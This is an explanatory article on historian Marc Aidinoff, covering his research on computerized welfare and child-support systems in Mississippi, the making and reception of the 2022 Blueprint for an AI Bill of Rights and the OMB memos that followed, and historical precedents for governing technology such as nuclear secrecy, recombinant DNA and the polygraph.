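# Marc Aidinoff on the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights and technology policy

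## Aidinoff's career and his history of computerized welfare

Marc Aidinoff is a historian of technology at Harvard University who has also worked in two US administrations. From 2021 to 2023 he served at the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP), which advises the president and coordinates federal science and technology policy. He was its chief of staff when it produced the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, a non-binding document of October 2022 about automated systems, meaning software that makes or helps make decisions about people. His views on AI policy are of interest largely because he had already spent years studying older automated systems, the computers that American states used to decide who would get welfare and who would pay for it.

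Aidinoff graduated from Harvard in 2012. He then worked on Barack Obama's presidential campaign and spent three years as a policy adviser in the administration, two of them as assistant policy director for Vice President Joe Biden, according to *PhD student Marc Aidinoff explores how technology impacts public policy* (MIT News, 2019). He left for a doctorate at MIT under David Kaiser, a physicist and historian of science with whom he later wrote about historical precedents for governing AI. For his research, he used presidential archives and old computer manuals and went to Mississippi, where he spent a semester at the state's university and taught summer courses to high school students in the Delta. MIT dates his dissertation to February 2022. He was already at OSTP by then, judging by the dates in the Institute for Advanced Study's *Marc Aidinoff*. According to his Harvard University faculty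 biography, *Marc Aidinoff*, he helped lead a team of 150 policymakers there. He is now an assistant professor in Harvard's Department of the History of Science.

### Welfare by computer in Mississippi

Aidinoff's dissertation, *A More Updated Union* (2022), covers computerization from 1968 to 2001. He uses the term for all the technical, social and cultural work of designing, installing and maintaining computer systems. He argues that following the computers of the welfare state leads to the South rather than Silicon Valley, an unusual setting for a history of computing. Southern Democrats wanted to rebuild their party's vote in a region that outsiders mocked as backward, and they could campaign on a promise to "never be last again." Networked computing was both a good symbol for that promise and a way of running a government.

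Mississippi founded its Central Data Processing Authority in 1968 to bring state computing under one agency. MAVERICS, the Mississippi Application Verification Eligibility Reporting and Information Control System, was an automated, networked tool for roughly the tasks listed in its name. In 2001 a related state agency built a very large facility to centralize the machines and technical staff that collected payments from citizens. Aidinoff describes this change as a move from a local system of uneven entitlements to "a national regime of extraction."

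For most of this period, the main cash program was Aid to Families with Dependent Children (AFDC). The Mississippi Department of Human Services' *Acronyms & Glossary* defines it as a program that made payments on behalf of children who lacked one parent's financial support because of death, disability or absence. A parent's absence could therefore qualify a child for payments, and a state with better records could start to look for the missing parent.

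The sequence below shows roughly how a case could move through such a system. It is a reconstruction based on state documents from 1999 onward and local reporting, not an example of Aidinoff's.

When a mother whose partner has left applies for cash aid, a caseworker looks her up and enters her circumstances, and the software helps verify that she is eligible. At this stage, Aidinoff writes, to seek help was to "wait for a caseworker to find you in the system." If the state approves her, it begins to pay her and also has a reason to pursue the father.

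The state may find an absent parent through his next job, because employers in Mississippi must report basic information about the people they hire, according to the Mississippi Department of Human Services' *Centralized Collections/Disbursement*. If he has left the state, other states should help, because cooperation in establishing paternity and locating absent parents is one of the conditions for federal money, according to the Mississippi Secretary of State's *Child Support History* (2013). Once he is under a support order with income withholding, his employer takes the money out of his wages and sends it, electronically if the employer prefers, to a Central Receipting and Disbursement Unit. A bill amendment before the Mississippi Legislature (1999) provided for that unit and for taking unpaid support out of a parent's state tax refund. The unit does the same work as the 2001 facility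 in the dissertation, though it is not certain that the two are the same.

Mississippi then keeps the child support paid to families on welfare as repayment for their cash aid, although states can choose whether to do this, the Tallahatchie News reported. Suppose the state pays a mother $200 a month and collects $150 from the father. Her household still has $200, but the public cost falls to $50, not counting administration. Aidinoff is referring to this shift when he writes that responsibility for paying for welfare moved from state and national government to noncustodial parents.

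PEER, the Mississippi legislature's watchdog committee, examined 286 cases and found that in 208 of them the child support division had not followed policy on suspending the licenses of parents who were behind on payments. More recently, the Clarke County Tribune reported that the division had still not digitized all of its cases, and that Mississippi had typically spent under $100 per case per year, compared with almost $400 nationally. These findings are hard to reconcile with any account of smooth automated discipline. They weaken the claim about who owes the money less, because a state can impose a debt on fathers and still be bad at collecting it.

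### Political choices as technical problems

Aidinoff mainly argues that computerization turned "normative policy choices about classes of people" into technological problems and thereby strengthened racialized systems of power. The rule on keeping child support illustrates this, though the example is not his. Whether a poor child should benefit when her father pays is a moral question that states can answer differently, but in a payment system the answer is one setting among many. A mother who objects to it is likely to end up discussing the status of a payment instead of the policy.

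Aidinoff's chapter "Computerizing a Covenant," in Cebul and Geismer's collection on professional-class liberals, *Mastery and Drift* (2025), examines why Democrats would have wanted to computerize welfare. The historian Henry Tonks summarizes the answer in "Thinking like a Technocrat," his review of the book for the Cleveland Review of Books. Republicans were attacking AFDC as inefficient, and Ronald Reagan did so with racialized talk of "welfare queens." Liberals such as Ray Mabus of Mississippi, Michael Dukakis of Massachusetts and Bill Clinton of Arkansas adopted computerized administration partly to blunt those attacks. Aidinoff writes that liberal politicians "claim to hate" politics. Treating welfare as a matter of sound management let them avoid arguing about whether poor mothers deserved it, and automatic deductions from fathers' bank accounts suited that approach.

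The strategy failed to protect AFDC, which Clinton himself, as president, replaced in 1996 with the harsher Temporary Assistance for Needy Families. Some Republicans shared the enthusiasm for computerized welfare. Tonks notes that Tommy Thompson, the Republican governor of Wisconsin, was one of its pioneers.

Aidinoff describes the welfare system before computers as local and uneven, and his argument is not a defense of its caseworkers. *I am a statistic* (2022), Yvonne Bramble's history of welfare computing in California, describes caseworkers of the 1960s who raided mothers' homes at night and searched their lives for signs of vice. Virginia Eubanks, who writes on technology and poverty, granted in *caseworkers vs computers* (2013) that automated eligibility systems could lower barriers to aid and spare clients some of that judgment and stigma. But she also warned of what happened in Indiana,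 where a $1.4 billion contract with IBM to modernize and privatize the eligibility system ended in disaster. A uniform rule may well be better for some clients than a hostile official, and Aidinoff's account allows for this. Much depends on what the rule is and whether a client can contest it. These are political questions, which is close to Aidinoff's point.

### From one state to the nation

Mississippi matters more to the argument because its systems were not purely its own. They spread through what Aidinoff calls "technological federalism," the movement of technical experts and equipment between states. An abstract for a conference paper, *The Big Blue Welfare State*, uses the same term and gives the most concrete example. The term and the Mississippi setting match Aidinoff's dissertation, but the abstract is unsigned, so its details can be attributed only to the paper, not to him.

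According to that paper, IBM punch-card machines made centralized retirement insurance possible under the New Deal, while county and state caseworkers continued to administer aid to poor single mothers into the 1970s. States then began to borrow systems from one another. One eligibility verification system went from Alaska to North Dakota and then to Mississippi. Consultants and large technology firms, above all IBM, brought the systems from state to state, and their business strategy was to pursue federal matching money. The federal government would pay part of the price of a qualifying system, which made buying one attractive to states short of cash. Caseworkers then had to adapt their routines to the imported system.

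The federal government gave states close to $1 billion in the 1980s to develop and run welfare computer systems, but federal departments monitored the spending poorly, according to *Welfare Programs* (1992), a report by GAO, the audit agency of Congress. GAO's *Food Stamp Automation*, a review of five states, did not find all the benefits that officials had expected, such as smaller staffs. Continued buying despite such results would fit Aidinoff's view that computers had symbolic as well as practical value, but the federal subsidy could explain it just as well.

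A study of one state can show in detail how the mechanism worked. The state's system came from Alaska by way of North Dakota, which is decent evidence that the mechanism was not only local. But the study cannot show how common the pattern was, or how much of the shift in costs the computers caused. Federal law is the obvious rival explanation. The Family Support Act of 1988 set standards for processing child support cases and deadlines for distributing the money in every state, so a state with only paper files would have faced the same demands. Aidinoff claims that computerization and neoliberal policy reinforced each other, which is a more modest claim than that the first caused the second, but harder to test. Comparing states that automated early with states that automated late would help.

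Route Fifty's *States' old systems can't track welfare recipients* (1997) reported on a federal survey which found that 26 percent of state welfare computer systems dated from the 1970s and that the oldest systems handled 53 percent of the cases. States did not have to check with one another before declaring someone eligible, so "national regime" seems too strong a term for eligibility systems in 1997. It suits child support better, because federal law required states to work together in that area.

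Bramble traces computerized checks on welfare recipients to California's Welfare Reform Act of 1971, under Reagan as governor and with Democrats in the legislature taking part. The act led to the Earnings Clearance System, a batch-processing system for finding fraud. A more ambitious plan to link all 58 county welfare offices to the state in near real time had been abandoned by January 1973, after state finance officials and several counties objected. In her account, the state was responding to a strong movement of mostly Black welfare recipients, technology companies oversold what the machines could do, and other states later copied the methods. This history supports Aidinoff's larger point that officials used the apparent neutrality of computers to settle a political conflict. But it complicates the claim that the trail leads to the South, because it starts earlier, in California, under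 a Republican governor.

Aidinoff is turning this research into a book, *Rebooting Liberalism: The Computerization of the Social Contract, 1974–2004*, which may contain a fuller answer. Harvard University still listed it as forthcoming in mid-2026.

### The "Jeffersonian" internet and the relief checks

In the welfare case, Democrats used computers to make a subject look less political, but Aidinoff has also written about the same generation of Democrats doing nearly the reverse. His chapter "Centrists against the Center," in Abbate and Dick's *Abstractions and Embodiments* (2022), is about how a decentralized computer network came to seem natural and attractive to American politicians in the 1990s. In 1964, Paul Baran of the RAND Corporation had proposed networks without a vulnerable center so that communications could survive an enemy attack. By the 1980s, personal computers had made decentralization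 also stand for the individual's resistance to the state. Neither idea was much help to a politician who wanted government to have a civilian role in building the network.

Al Gore, then a senator, was looking for such a role. He feared that private firms alone would build too little, or dozens of incompatible parts, and he proposed federal "seed capital" to draw in private investment. In a 1991 essay in *Scientific American*, he compared unused information to grain rotting in silos, and capitalism and representative democracy to parallel computers, which spread their processing over many small units. He also invoked Thomas Jefferson, long a symbol in American politics of the independent farmer and of suspicion of central power. Clinton, whose middle name is Jefferson, also drew on Jefferson in his 1992 campaign.

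Mitchell Kapor, co-founder of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, an online civil liberties group, wrote in the same issue of the magazine in a legalistic style, without mentioning the Founding Fathers. After Clinton and Gore won, he moved the group's office from Massachusetts to Washington, and by 1993 he was calling the network he wanted Jeffersonian. Private companies would own the cables, and the federal government would fund research, help promote standards, and protect privacy and free speech. Aidinoff treats the backbone network's move to private operation in 1995 as a compromise with the state rather than a rejection of it.

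Kapor's change of vocabulary is the best evidence in the chapter, because it shows an advocate adopting the winning party's language when it became useful. It is less clear whether the language altered the network. Aidinoff argues that political narrative shaped design choices, but he documents more fully that it helped to sell them. He also argues that "Jeffersonian" carried echoes of the plantation and appealed to a centrist idea of the white voter, though he supports this more with the history of the symbol and the party than with quotations from Gore or Kapor. By 1996 the word had spread beyond the Democrats. Newt Gingrich, the Republican speaker of the House, was using Jefferson to promote a more libertarian internet, and a father in Weymouth, Massachusetts, was describing his website as Jeffersonian democracy. The site published school committee papers, most of them from two members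 who wanted an "America First" curriculum.

On March 10, 2021, as Washington prepared another round of pandemic payments, Aidinoff published the essay *The History of Using Computers to Distribute Benefits Like Biden's Relief Checks* (2021) in the *Washington Post*'s history section. According to its summary line, when government technology fails, the cause is as often bad policy as a broken machine. In a sentence quoted in MIT History's *Mark Aidinoff, PhD Candidate* (2021), he traces to the New Deal policymakers' faith that the federal government has the technical ability to "sort out who is and is not deserving of public support." On this view, a late or missing check may result from the decision to sort people, which better software would not change.

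## The Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights: its making, content and reception

Seven months after Aidinoff's essay on relief checks, the leaders of OSTP proposed that Americans should have rights against automated systems, including the kind he had studied in Mississippi. Eric Lander was the office's director and President Biden's science adviser, and Alondra Nelson was its deputy director for science and society. In *Americans Need a Bill of Rights for an AI-Powered World*, published in *WIRED* on October 8, Lander and Nelson (2021) recalled that Americans had adopted the original Bill of Rights as a check on their new government. They thought the country now needed a similar check on its technologies, and left the exact list of rights open for discussion.

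The article also made the more practical argument that society should not accept AI systems that harm many people, since it does not accept medicines, cars or toys that do. Kisselburgh and Rotenberg (2021) picked out this comparison in their response, *Next Steps on the U.S. AI Bill of Rights*. Axios' *White House science advisers call for an "AI Bill of Rights"* (2021) raised the point that regulating AI well requires first deciding how to balance power among individuals, companies and the government, which is close to Aidinoff's point about welfare. Lander seems to have had legal force in mind, since he said at a Stanford conference later that year that the bill of rights would be a basis for regulation and legislation (TechTarget, 2021).

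### How OSTP wrote it

Nelson led the work, and two computer scientists at OSTP helped write the document. Suresh Venkatasubramanian of Brown University was at OSTP from May 2021 to August 2022. Sorelle Friedler of Haverford College was assistant director for data and democracy.

Aidinoff's own role is less clear. Harvard University credits him with helping to lead the staff on "key initiatives," including the Blueprint and guidance on public access to federally funded research, which describes a management role across several projects. *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights* (Nelson, Friedler and Fields-Meyer, 2022), the announcement that OSTP posted on publication day, does not mention him, and he is not named among the officials who opened the public panel discussions. The announcement's third signatory, Ami Fields-Meyer, was chief of staff of Nelson's division, a different job from Aidinoff's.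 This evidence does not support calling Aidinoff the Blueprint's drafter.

The consultation lasted a year. According to the appendix of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy's *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights* (2022), the office held six panel discussions with outside organizations, on subjects from consumer rights to health care. It also asked for written comments on biometric technologies, such as face recognition, and received 130 responses. Respondents included the American Civil Liberties Union and the Teamsters union, as well as Microsoft, Palantir and the face-recognition company Clearview AI. About 300 people joined two listening sessions on biometric technologies.

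The panel on social welfare came closest to Aidinoff's field. Several panelists warned that a system may save an agency work by shifting it onto the people who need help. Some wanted governments to use automated decisions only to grant benefits, never to take them away. The text OSTP published is less strict, and allows automated systems to play a part in decisions that go against people, provided that a human also considers them.

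Federal agencies also gave their views, which took time. In *Unpacking the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*, Hendrix (2022) interviewed Venkatasubramanian a week after the Blueprint's publication, together with Alex Engler, who studied algorithms and policy at the Brookings Institution. Venkatasubramanian said that OSTP had tested its ideas with agencies while drafting, to see whether the advice was useful to them. Hiring alone involved both the Department of Labor and the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which have different powers. Some people in government asked why OSTP was being so negative about technology. Venkatasubramanian compared the safeguards to seat belts, which allow people to drive faster.

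OSTP published the Blueprint on October 4, 2022. The secretary of health and human services and the heads of several other agencies appeared with Nelson at the launch, according to the Computing Research Association's post *White House Announces New Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights* (2022). The same day, the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Key Actions to Advance Tech Accountability* (2022) listed related work by federal agencies. Venkatasubramanian said the list partly recorded what agencies were already doing, so it is weak evidence that the Blueprint changed their behavior.

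### Five principles and a two-part test

The document runs to 73 pages because each principle comes with reasons, detailed expectations and examples from existing law or practice. The principles themselves are short:

- **Safe and effective systems.** Developers should consult the people a system will affect, test it before use and be willing to abandon it.
- **Algorithmic discrimination protections.** Systems should not contribute to unjustified worse treatment of people because of race, sex, age, disability or another characteristic that the law protects.
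- **Data privacy.** Systems should collect only the data they strictly need, and people should have a say in its use.
- **Notice and explanation.** People should know that a system is in use, and how and why it contributed to an outcome that affects them.
- **Human alternatives, consideration and fallback.** People should be able to opt out where appropriate, and to reach a person who can put a problem right.

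Few of these ideas were new. OSTP itself pointed to privacy principles that go back to *Records, Computers, and the Rights of Citizens*, a 1973 report to the Department of Health, Education, and Welfare. Friedler and Selbst (2025), in *The OMB Artificial Intelligence Memoranda*, trace the Blueprint to about a decade of work by civil rights groups, researchers, companies and government. Its five principles roughly match the five found in more than half of the 84 sets of AI principles in a 2019 survey. The Blueprint went further than most in explaining how to carry them out.

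The principles apply to any system that passes a two-part test: it must be automated, and it must have the potential to meaningfully affect people's rights, opportunities or access to critical resources and services. OSTP defined automated systems very broadly as computation that helps to make decisions, inform policy or collect data, excluding background infrastructure such as web hosting. The principles would therefore cover a spreadsheet that ranks applicants for public housing but not a far more advanced program that plays chess.

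The test also covers the kind of system Aidinoff's dissertation describes. OSTP's examples include software that matches records for benefit decisions and algorithms that can garnish wages. Mississippi's welfare and child support computers did similar work decades earlier.

### The client who lost home care

OSTP illustrated the principle of notice and explanation with the case of an older client with disabilities who lost home health care funded by Medicaid, the public insurance program for people with low incomes. The decision went against past practice, and the client's lawyer could not find out the reason until a witness said at a court hearing that the state had recently adopted a new algorithm to determine eligibility. The other four principles also bear on the case.

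The Blueprint covers the algorithm because it helps decide who gets health care and a government benefit. Before switching to it, the state should have consulted people who receive home care and compared the algorithm's results with those of the existing procedure. The comparison would probably have identified clients who were about to lose care they would previously have kept. The state could then have corrected the algorithm or decided not to use it. It should also have checked whether the cuts fell unfairly on particular groups, such as people with one type of disability. The example gives no evidence on whether they did.

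Health data count as sensitive, so the state should have used only what the decision required. It should also have arranged regular, independent audits of the data's accuracy instead of relying on clients to find the mistakes.

The client should have heard about the new algorithm before the state applied it or, at the latest, during its use. An explanation should have come with the decision or soon afterward, in a form the lawyer could use for an appeal. For such high-stakes decisions, OSTP wanted states and companies to use only models whose full behavior they could explain in advance.

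A person with the power to reverse the decision should also have been available, if possible before the care stopped. If the appeal succeeded, the state would have to correct the decision throughout its system and undo the consequences. Another of OSTP's examples shows why these requirements were needed. A hospital's software confused a patient's medication history with her dog's. She tracked down the explanation, but her doctors were afraid to override the system, and she went without pain relief.

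The Blueprint's expectations do not determine how much care the client should get. A state that wanted to save money could cut everyone's hours and still meet most of them, if it used a well-tested algorithm, explained the cuts clearly and ran a competent appeals office. Someone would still have to make the choice that Aidinoff calls normative, although the client could at least see who had made it. Aidinoff does not appear to have applied his welfare history to the Blueprint himself.

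### Criticisms and replies

Aidinoff does not appear to have published a defense of the Blueprint either. The replies to its critics come mainly from Venkatasubramanian and Friedler.

The most common complaint was that the Blueprint is not binding. The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy's *About this Document* states that the Blueprint is "non-binding and does not constitute U.S. government policy." It creates no right enforceable in court. The HR Policy Association's *White House Issues Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights* (2022), a summary for employers, described even the word "blueprint" as a step back from what the White House had first called for. Engler, who supported the approach, thought calling the document a bill of rights was probably a communications error.

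Venkatasubramanian replied that OSTP does not make laws or regulations, and that it needs lawyers present even to talk to regulators. If the office had held out for a law, he said, the document might never have appeared. He hoped that agencies, state legislatures and advocates would take up the principles bit by bit. Nelson and colleagues likewise imagined project managers using the Blueprint as a checklist and parents using it to question schools. Venkatasubramanian's reply explains the limits of OSTP's powers well but justifies the title less well, since Lander had spoken of regulation and people expect a bill of rights to be enforceable. Engler made a better argument for publishing it anyway. He said that the first Trump administration had produced a great deal of AI policy without dealing broadly with civil liberties, and that a White House statement on the subject carried more weight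 than another set of corporate ethics principles.

In January 2024, Upturn (2024), a technology policy nonprofit, cited the Blueprint in a complaint against Deloitte, whose software Texas uses for Medicaid eligibility. Upturn argued that Deloitte had not shown that the software was consistent with principles such as those in the Blueprint and in a presidential order. Because the Blueprint is non-binding, it can support a case in this way but is unlikely to win one alone.

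The treatment of police and security agencies is harder to defend. Under the disclaimer, the principles do not limit any lawful activity by these agencies, and protecting sources and methods may have to take priority over notice. National security and defense have separate safeguards. According to The Nexus of Privacy's *White House Releases a "Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights"*, Upturn worried that this meant "a different, softer set of rules and principles." Engler called law enforcement "an enormous and somewhat disconcerting gap" in the list of agency actions.

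OSTP answered in the disclaimer itself that these agencies remain subject to the courts, to privacy and civil liberties oversight, and to existing federal policies on AI. Venkatasubramanian claimed little more, saying that investigative tools raised many known concerns and had very little governance, partly because police use them long before any evidence reaches a courtroom. Secrecy makes sense during a live investigation but is harder to justify in one of the Blueprint's own examples, a watch list of people whom software had linked to gun violence. OSTP wrote that the public deserved to understand how such a system worked, yet under its disclaimer the police could probably decline to explain.

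Critics also objected that the scope was too wide. Venkatasubramanian had heard a similar complaint during the biometrics consultation, when people said that OSTP was not using their definition of biometrics. Others wanted a list of good and bad technologies. A broad test does have a drawback, because developers cannot always tell in advance which uses will have a "meaningful" effect.

He replied that government should ask who is being hurt instead of trying to define AI. Definitions also invite evasion. A company may call logistic regression, a fairly simple statistical method, AI to sell a product, while an agency that would rather not disclose its use of the same method can say it is not AI. Engler agreed that some of the most consequential models, such as those for mortgage and car loans, can be quite simple. Venkatasubramanian also predicted that the European Union would have great difficulty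 defining AI in its AI Act. The EU passed the act in 2024 with a definition, so the difficulty did not prevent the law, but his point about evasion still holds.

The Blueprint's advice could also conflict with that of the AI Risk Management Framework, which the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal standards body, published in January 2023. NIST's framework lets an organization decide which risks matter and how much risk to tolerate, whereas the Blueprint starts from a fixed list of rights, opportunities and services. A benefits agency with a high tolerance for error might therefore satisfy NIST's framework while wrongly cutting off clients.

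Friedler and Selbst accept the contrast but count it in the Blueprint's favor. They argue that an organization with a high risk tolerance can implement NIST's framework while doing little or nothing about risk. Friedler is defending her own work, but the argument is sound, though it does not show that the two documents are incompatible. The Blueprint can set out which harms an organization must prevent, and NIST's framework can help the organization find and measure them.

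### The budget-office memos

The Blueprint's main legal effect came through the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees how federal agencies carry out the president's policies. In October 2023, Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on AI, which directed OMB to set minimum practices for government AI that affects people's rights or safety, drawing where appropriate on the Blueprint and NIST's framework. OMB had a 26-page draft ready two days later, so it must have started work before the order. It issued the final memo on March 28, 2024.

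Friedler, who contributed to the memo, and Andrew Selbst, a law professor at UCLA, show that the memo drew heavily on the Blueprint. Its definition of "rights-impacting" AI has the same three parts as the Blueprint's test, with slightly different wording, and several phrases about testing are identical. The Blueprint was advisory, but OMB required agencies to adopt the memo's practices by December 1, 2024, or stop using any system that didn't comply, unless they had a waiver or an extension.

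OMB also narrowed the Blueprint. Its memo applied only to federal agencies, and it covered rights-impacting AI only if the system's output was a principal basis for a decision. But OMB also ruled that no system was too simple to count as AI, so each side of the argument over scope got part of what it wanted. The memo gave privacy little separate attention. Friedler and Selbst suggest this was partly because some officials thought the Privacy Act of 1974 already dealt with it.

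Donald Trump revoked Biden's order when he returned to office in January 2025, and OMB replaced the memo on April 3. Friedler and Selbst compared the old and new memos later that year and found more continuity than they had expected. The table summarizes their comparison, which does not cover any changes in 2026.

| Subject | March 2024 memo | April 2025 memo |
|---|---|---|
| Main categories | "Rights-impacting" and "safety-impacting" AI | A single "high-impact" category, covering largely the same systems |
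| Testing, impact assessments and monitoring | Required | Kept, with less detail |
| Systems that do not comply | Agencies must stop using them | Kept |
| Human review and appeals | Required where practicable | Kept |
| Notifying people whom a decision harms | Required | Dropped |
| Option to opt out | Required | Dropped |
| Discrimination | Unlawful discrimination, harmful bias and reduced equity | Possible violations of civil rights law; the words "bias" and "equity" are gone |
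| Election systems and many education systems | On the list of systems that OMB presumed to need safeguards | Removed from the list |

Friedler and Selbst argue that much of the structure survived because agencies need something between broad principles and daily practice. Another possible reason, based on their own history, is that laws passed in 2020 and 2022 required OMB to issue guidance, and that an executive order from Trump's first term, which Biden never rescinded, had already set principles for federal AI. Some of this structure would probably have existed without the Blueprint. Its influence is clearest in the protections for individuals, and OMB dropped two of the most important ones in 2025.

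The loss of notice is the more serious of the two. OSTP had called notice a prerequisite for the other protections. In the home-care case, for example, a client who does not know about an algorithm has little reason to ask a person to check it. The 2025 memo still requires federal agencies to offer an appeals process but no longer requires them to notify the people who may need it. Neither memo would have directly helped the client in OSTP's example, because a state made that decision.

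Compliance was uneven even under the 2024 memo. The Department of Veterans Affairs reported 229 uses of AI, of which 145 affected rights or safety. It had extensions for almost all of those, but it assessed the remaining systems in detail. The Justice Department reported 240 uses, 140 of them affecting rights or safety, and took no extensions. It listed the key risks as "None" for every system in use that it had to assess, including ShotSpotter, a gunshot detection system with well-known inaccuracies and false alerts. By then binding rules covered law enforcement, but they relied on the department to report its own risks.

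## Three precedents for governing AI: nuclear secrecy, recombinant DNA and the polygraph

Aidinoff and David Kaiser, his former doctoral adviser, have used history to argue that society cannot let the makers of a technology set their own limits. They make this argument in *Novel Technologies and the Choices We Make*, an essay for *Issues in Science and Technology*, and at greater length in *We've Been Here Before*, a chapter in a 2025 University of Pennsylvania Press volume on AI and science.

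People looking for a precedent for AI often choose the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, or the 1975 meeting at Asilomar, California, where biologists discussed gene splicing. Aidinoff and Kaiser think a single analogy is too narrow, and they add the polygraph. Nuclear weapons raised questions about national security, gene splicing about the health of a neighborhood, and forensic tools such as the polygraph raise questions about a person's civil rights. They do not think any of the three matches AI perfectly.

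### Nuclear secrecy

Chemists in Berlin found the first sign of nuclear fission in December 1938. The following spring Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled to New York, asked his colleagues to stop publishing on the subject. Some refused because they wanted credit for their discoveries. Szilard then proposed that physicists submit papers as usual, which would record who had found what first, while journal editors held back the sensitive ones. Some journals agreed, but he could not enforce the plan. It also backfired when Igor Kurchatov and other Soviet physicists noticed that the *Physical Review* was printing much less about fission, took this as confirmation that a weapon was possible, and pressed Moscow harder to act.

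From June 1942 the Manhattan Project controlled people and materials as well as papers. Congress made much of this permanent in the Atomic Energy Act of 1946. Whole categories of nuclear information were now "born secret," or classified from the start, and officials released them only after review. The act also gave the government a monopoly on the materials for a bomb or a reactor, which kept private companies out of nuclear power until Congress loosened the rules in 1954.

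Officials soon began using the secrecy system against scientists who disagreed with the government. After the Federation of Atomic Scientists lobbied successfully for civilian control of the nuclear program, the FBI and the House Committee on Un-American Activities smeared several of its members with selective leaks and claims of communist sympathies. Officials often refused to show the accused scientists' lawyers the relevant information, citing national security. The 1954 hearing against J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had led the wartime laboratory, was a late example of a practice that was by then routine.

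Secrecy also failed to stop the spread of the bomb. The Soviet Union built fission and fusion weapons within a few years of the war, with some help from spies. Aidinoff and Kaiser add that overzealous secrecy "arguably" sped up the arms race. This is the weakest step in their account, because the espionage shows that the system leaked, not that a more open one would have slowed the Soviet Union.

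Their account ends in the 1950s, and the later record is better. Vermeer (2024), in *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, a study for the research organization RAND, recalls President Kennedy's fear that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. Only ten have ever acquired them, and one of those countries, South Africa, later gave up its weapons. Vermeer notes that efforts against proliferation focused on things inspectors can track, such as uranium, plutonium, weapons tests and missiles. Together, the two accounts suggest that governments did badly at containing nuclear knowledge but somewhat better with nuclear material.

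### Recombinant DNA in Cambridge

In 1974 a group of molecular biologists led by Paul Berg of Stanford went further than Szilard and asked colleagues to suspend some of the research itself. New recombinant DNA techniques let scientists join genetic material from different organisms. Berg's group worried that a harmless microbe might acquire a cancer gene, or that a dangerous one might become resistant to antibiotics. Unlike bomb work, these experiments took place in ordinary laboratories in the middle of cities.

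Most researchers respected the pause. At Asilomar in February 1975, they proposed a system for judging the risk of each experiment and matching the containment to that risk. In June 1976, the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main federal funder of medical research, based its guidelines for the scientists it funded mainly on these proposals.

The story is usually told as a success for responsible scientists, and it ends there. Aidinoff and Kaiser continue it in Cambridge, Massachusetts, home of Harvard and MIT. On the evening of the NIH announcement, Mayor Alfred Vellucci opened a special hearing on the research and told the audience the debate had to be public. The new Cambridge Experimentation Review Board had to agree on rules that the city council would accept, or the city would ban the work.

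The board met in public twice a week throughout the autumn. On some evenings scientists explained their planned experiments to people with no training in biology, and on others the board staged debates between rival safety proposals. It eventually asked for more than NIH did, including a five-person biohazards committee and regular laboratory inspections. In early February 1977 the council unanimously adopted the ordinance, which applied to all recombinant DNA work in the city, whoever funded it.

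Cambridge then did so well in biotechnology that it earned the nickname "Genetown." Aidinoff and Kaiser partly credit the ordinance, because it built public trust and gave researchers clear rules. The case is good evidence that strict local rules need not drive an industry away, but weaker evidence that they helped, since Harvard and MIT would probably have attracted biotechnology companies anyway. Civic groups in Ann Arbor, Bloomington, Princeton, San Diego and other cities also worked out local rules, and comparing how the industry fared in each city would be a better test.

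Asilomar may also have been more successful than the two historians allow. They describe the participants as almost entirely life scientists. Vermeer, drawing on a later account by Berg, counts lawyers, journalists and government officials among the roughly 140 people there, and reports that university and industrial laboratories universally observed the moratorium. Berg had reason to judge his own conference favorably, but a voluntary pause that everyone kept still counts against the general claim that such pauses hardly ever suffice. The stronger point comes from Cambridge, where residents also wanted a say in whether the work went on next door, while the scientists had mostly discussed how to do it safely.

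The longer version of the essay adds a second example from the same decade, the National Research Act of 1974. Congress passed it after the exposure of the Tuskegee study, in which researchers had abused Black men with syphilis. The act required local boards to review federally funded research on people, and each board had to include someone who represented nonscientific concerns. Aidinoff and Kaiser think these rules now fit AI badly, because few people have agreed to let developers train systems on their medical records or photographs, and the harm may come long after the data is collected.

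### The polygraph in court and at work

In 1921 John Larson, a physiology student and police officer, invented a polygraph that recorded blood pressure as a continuous line, so that an operator could watch for changes from a person's baseline. Eager to use it, he tried it on 90 women suspected of stealing a diamond from a boardinghouse. One woman's blood pressure fell sharply under questioning, but she confessed only after days of further interrogation, so it is hard to know how much the machine contributed. Newspapers renamed it the "lie detector," to Larson's chagrin. August Vollmer, the police chief of Berkeley, hoped the machine would make a distrusted police force look scientific.

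Judges were more skeptical. James Frye, on trial for murder in 1922, said that his earlier confession had been forced, and the psychologist William Marston gave him a blood-pressure test that supported his denial. The trial judge refused to admit the result as evidence. According to *Scientific Validity of Polygraph Testing*, a 1983 report by Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, an appeals court agreed because a scientific method first needed "general acceptance" in its field. This requirement, known as the Frye test, was the leading standard for new kinds of scientific evidence until the Supreme Court's *Daubert* decision of 1993 gave judges more responsibility for assessing the science.

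The ruling did not stop employers from using the polygraph. Aidinoff and Kaiser misread the 1983 report when they cite it for an estimate of more than a million employment tests a year. The Office of Technology Assessment gave that figure for all tests outside the federal government and estimated that 300,000 were for employment. The office also wrote that private employers seemed to account for most testing, which is hard to reconcile with its own numbers, but nothing in the report supports a million employment tests.

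The agency found some evidence that the polygraph did better than chance in investigations of a specific crime, though with error rates that could be significant. It found no research that established the test's validity for screening personnel. When few employees are guilty, even an accurate test can flag more innocent people than guilty ones. If one employee in 1,000 is guilty and the test is right 99 percent of the time, it will probably catch the guilty employee, but it will also flag about ten of the 999 innocent ones. Roughly ten of every eleven people flagged will be innocent.

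In their Issues in Science and Technology essay, Aidinoff and Kaiser write that the polygraph never came under the kind of democratic control that recombinant DNA did, and they call the outcome "the unchecked propagation of an unreliable technology." But they leave out the Employee Polygraph Protection Act of 1988, which Congress passed after labor unions lobbied for it. The act forbids most private employers to require, request or suggest a lie detector test, or to punish anyone for refusing one. Employers who break it risk a civil penalty of up to $10,000 and lawsuits from workers. Congress made exceptions for security firms, companies that handle controlled drugs, and investigations of theft or similar losses where the employer has a reasonable suspicion. Before the act, 19 states and the District of Columbia had already made it illegal to ask employees to take a test.

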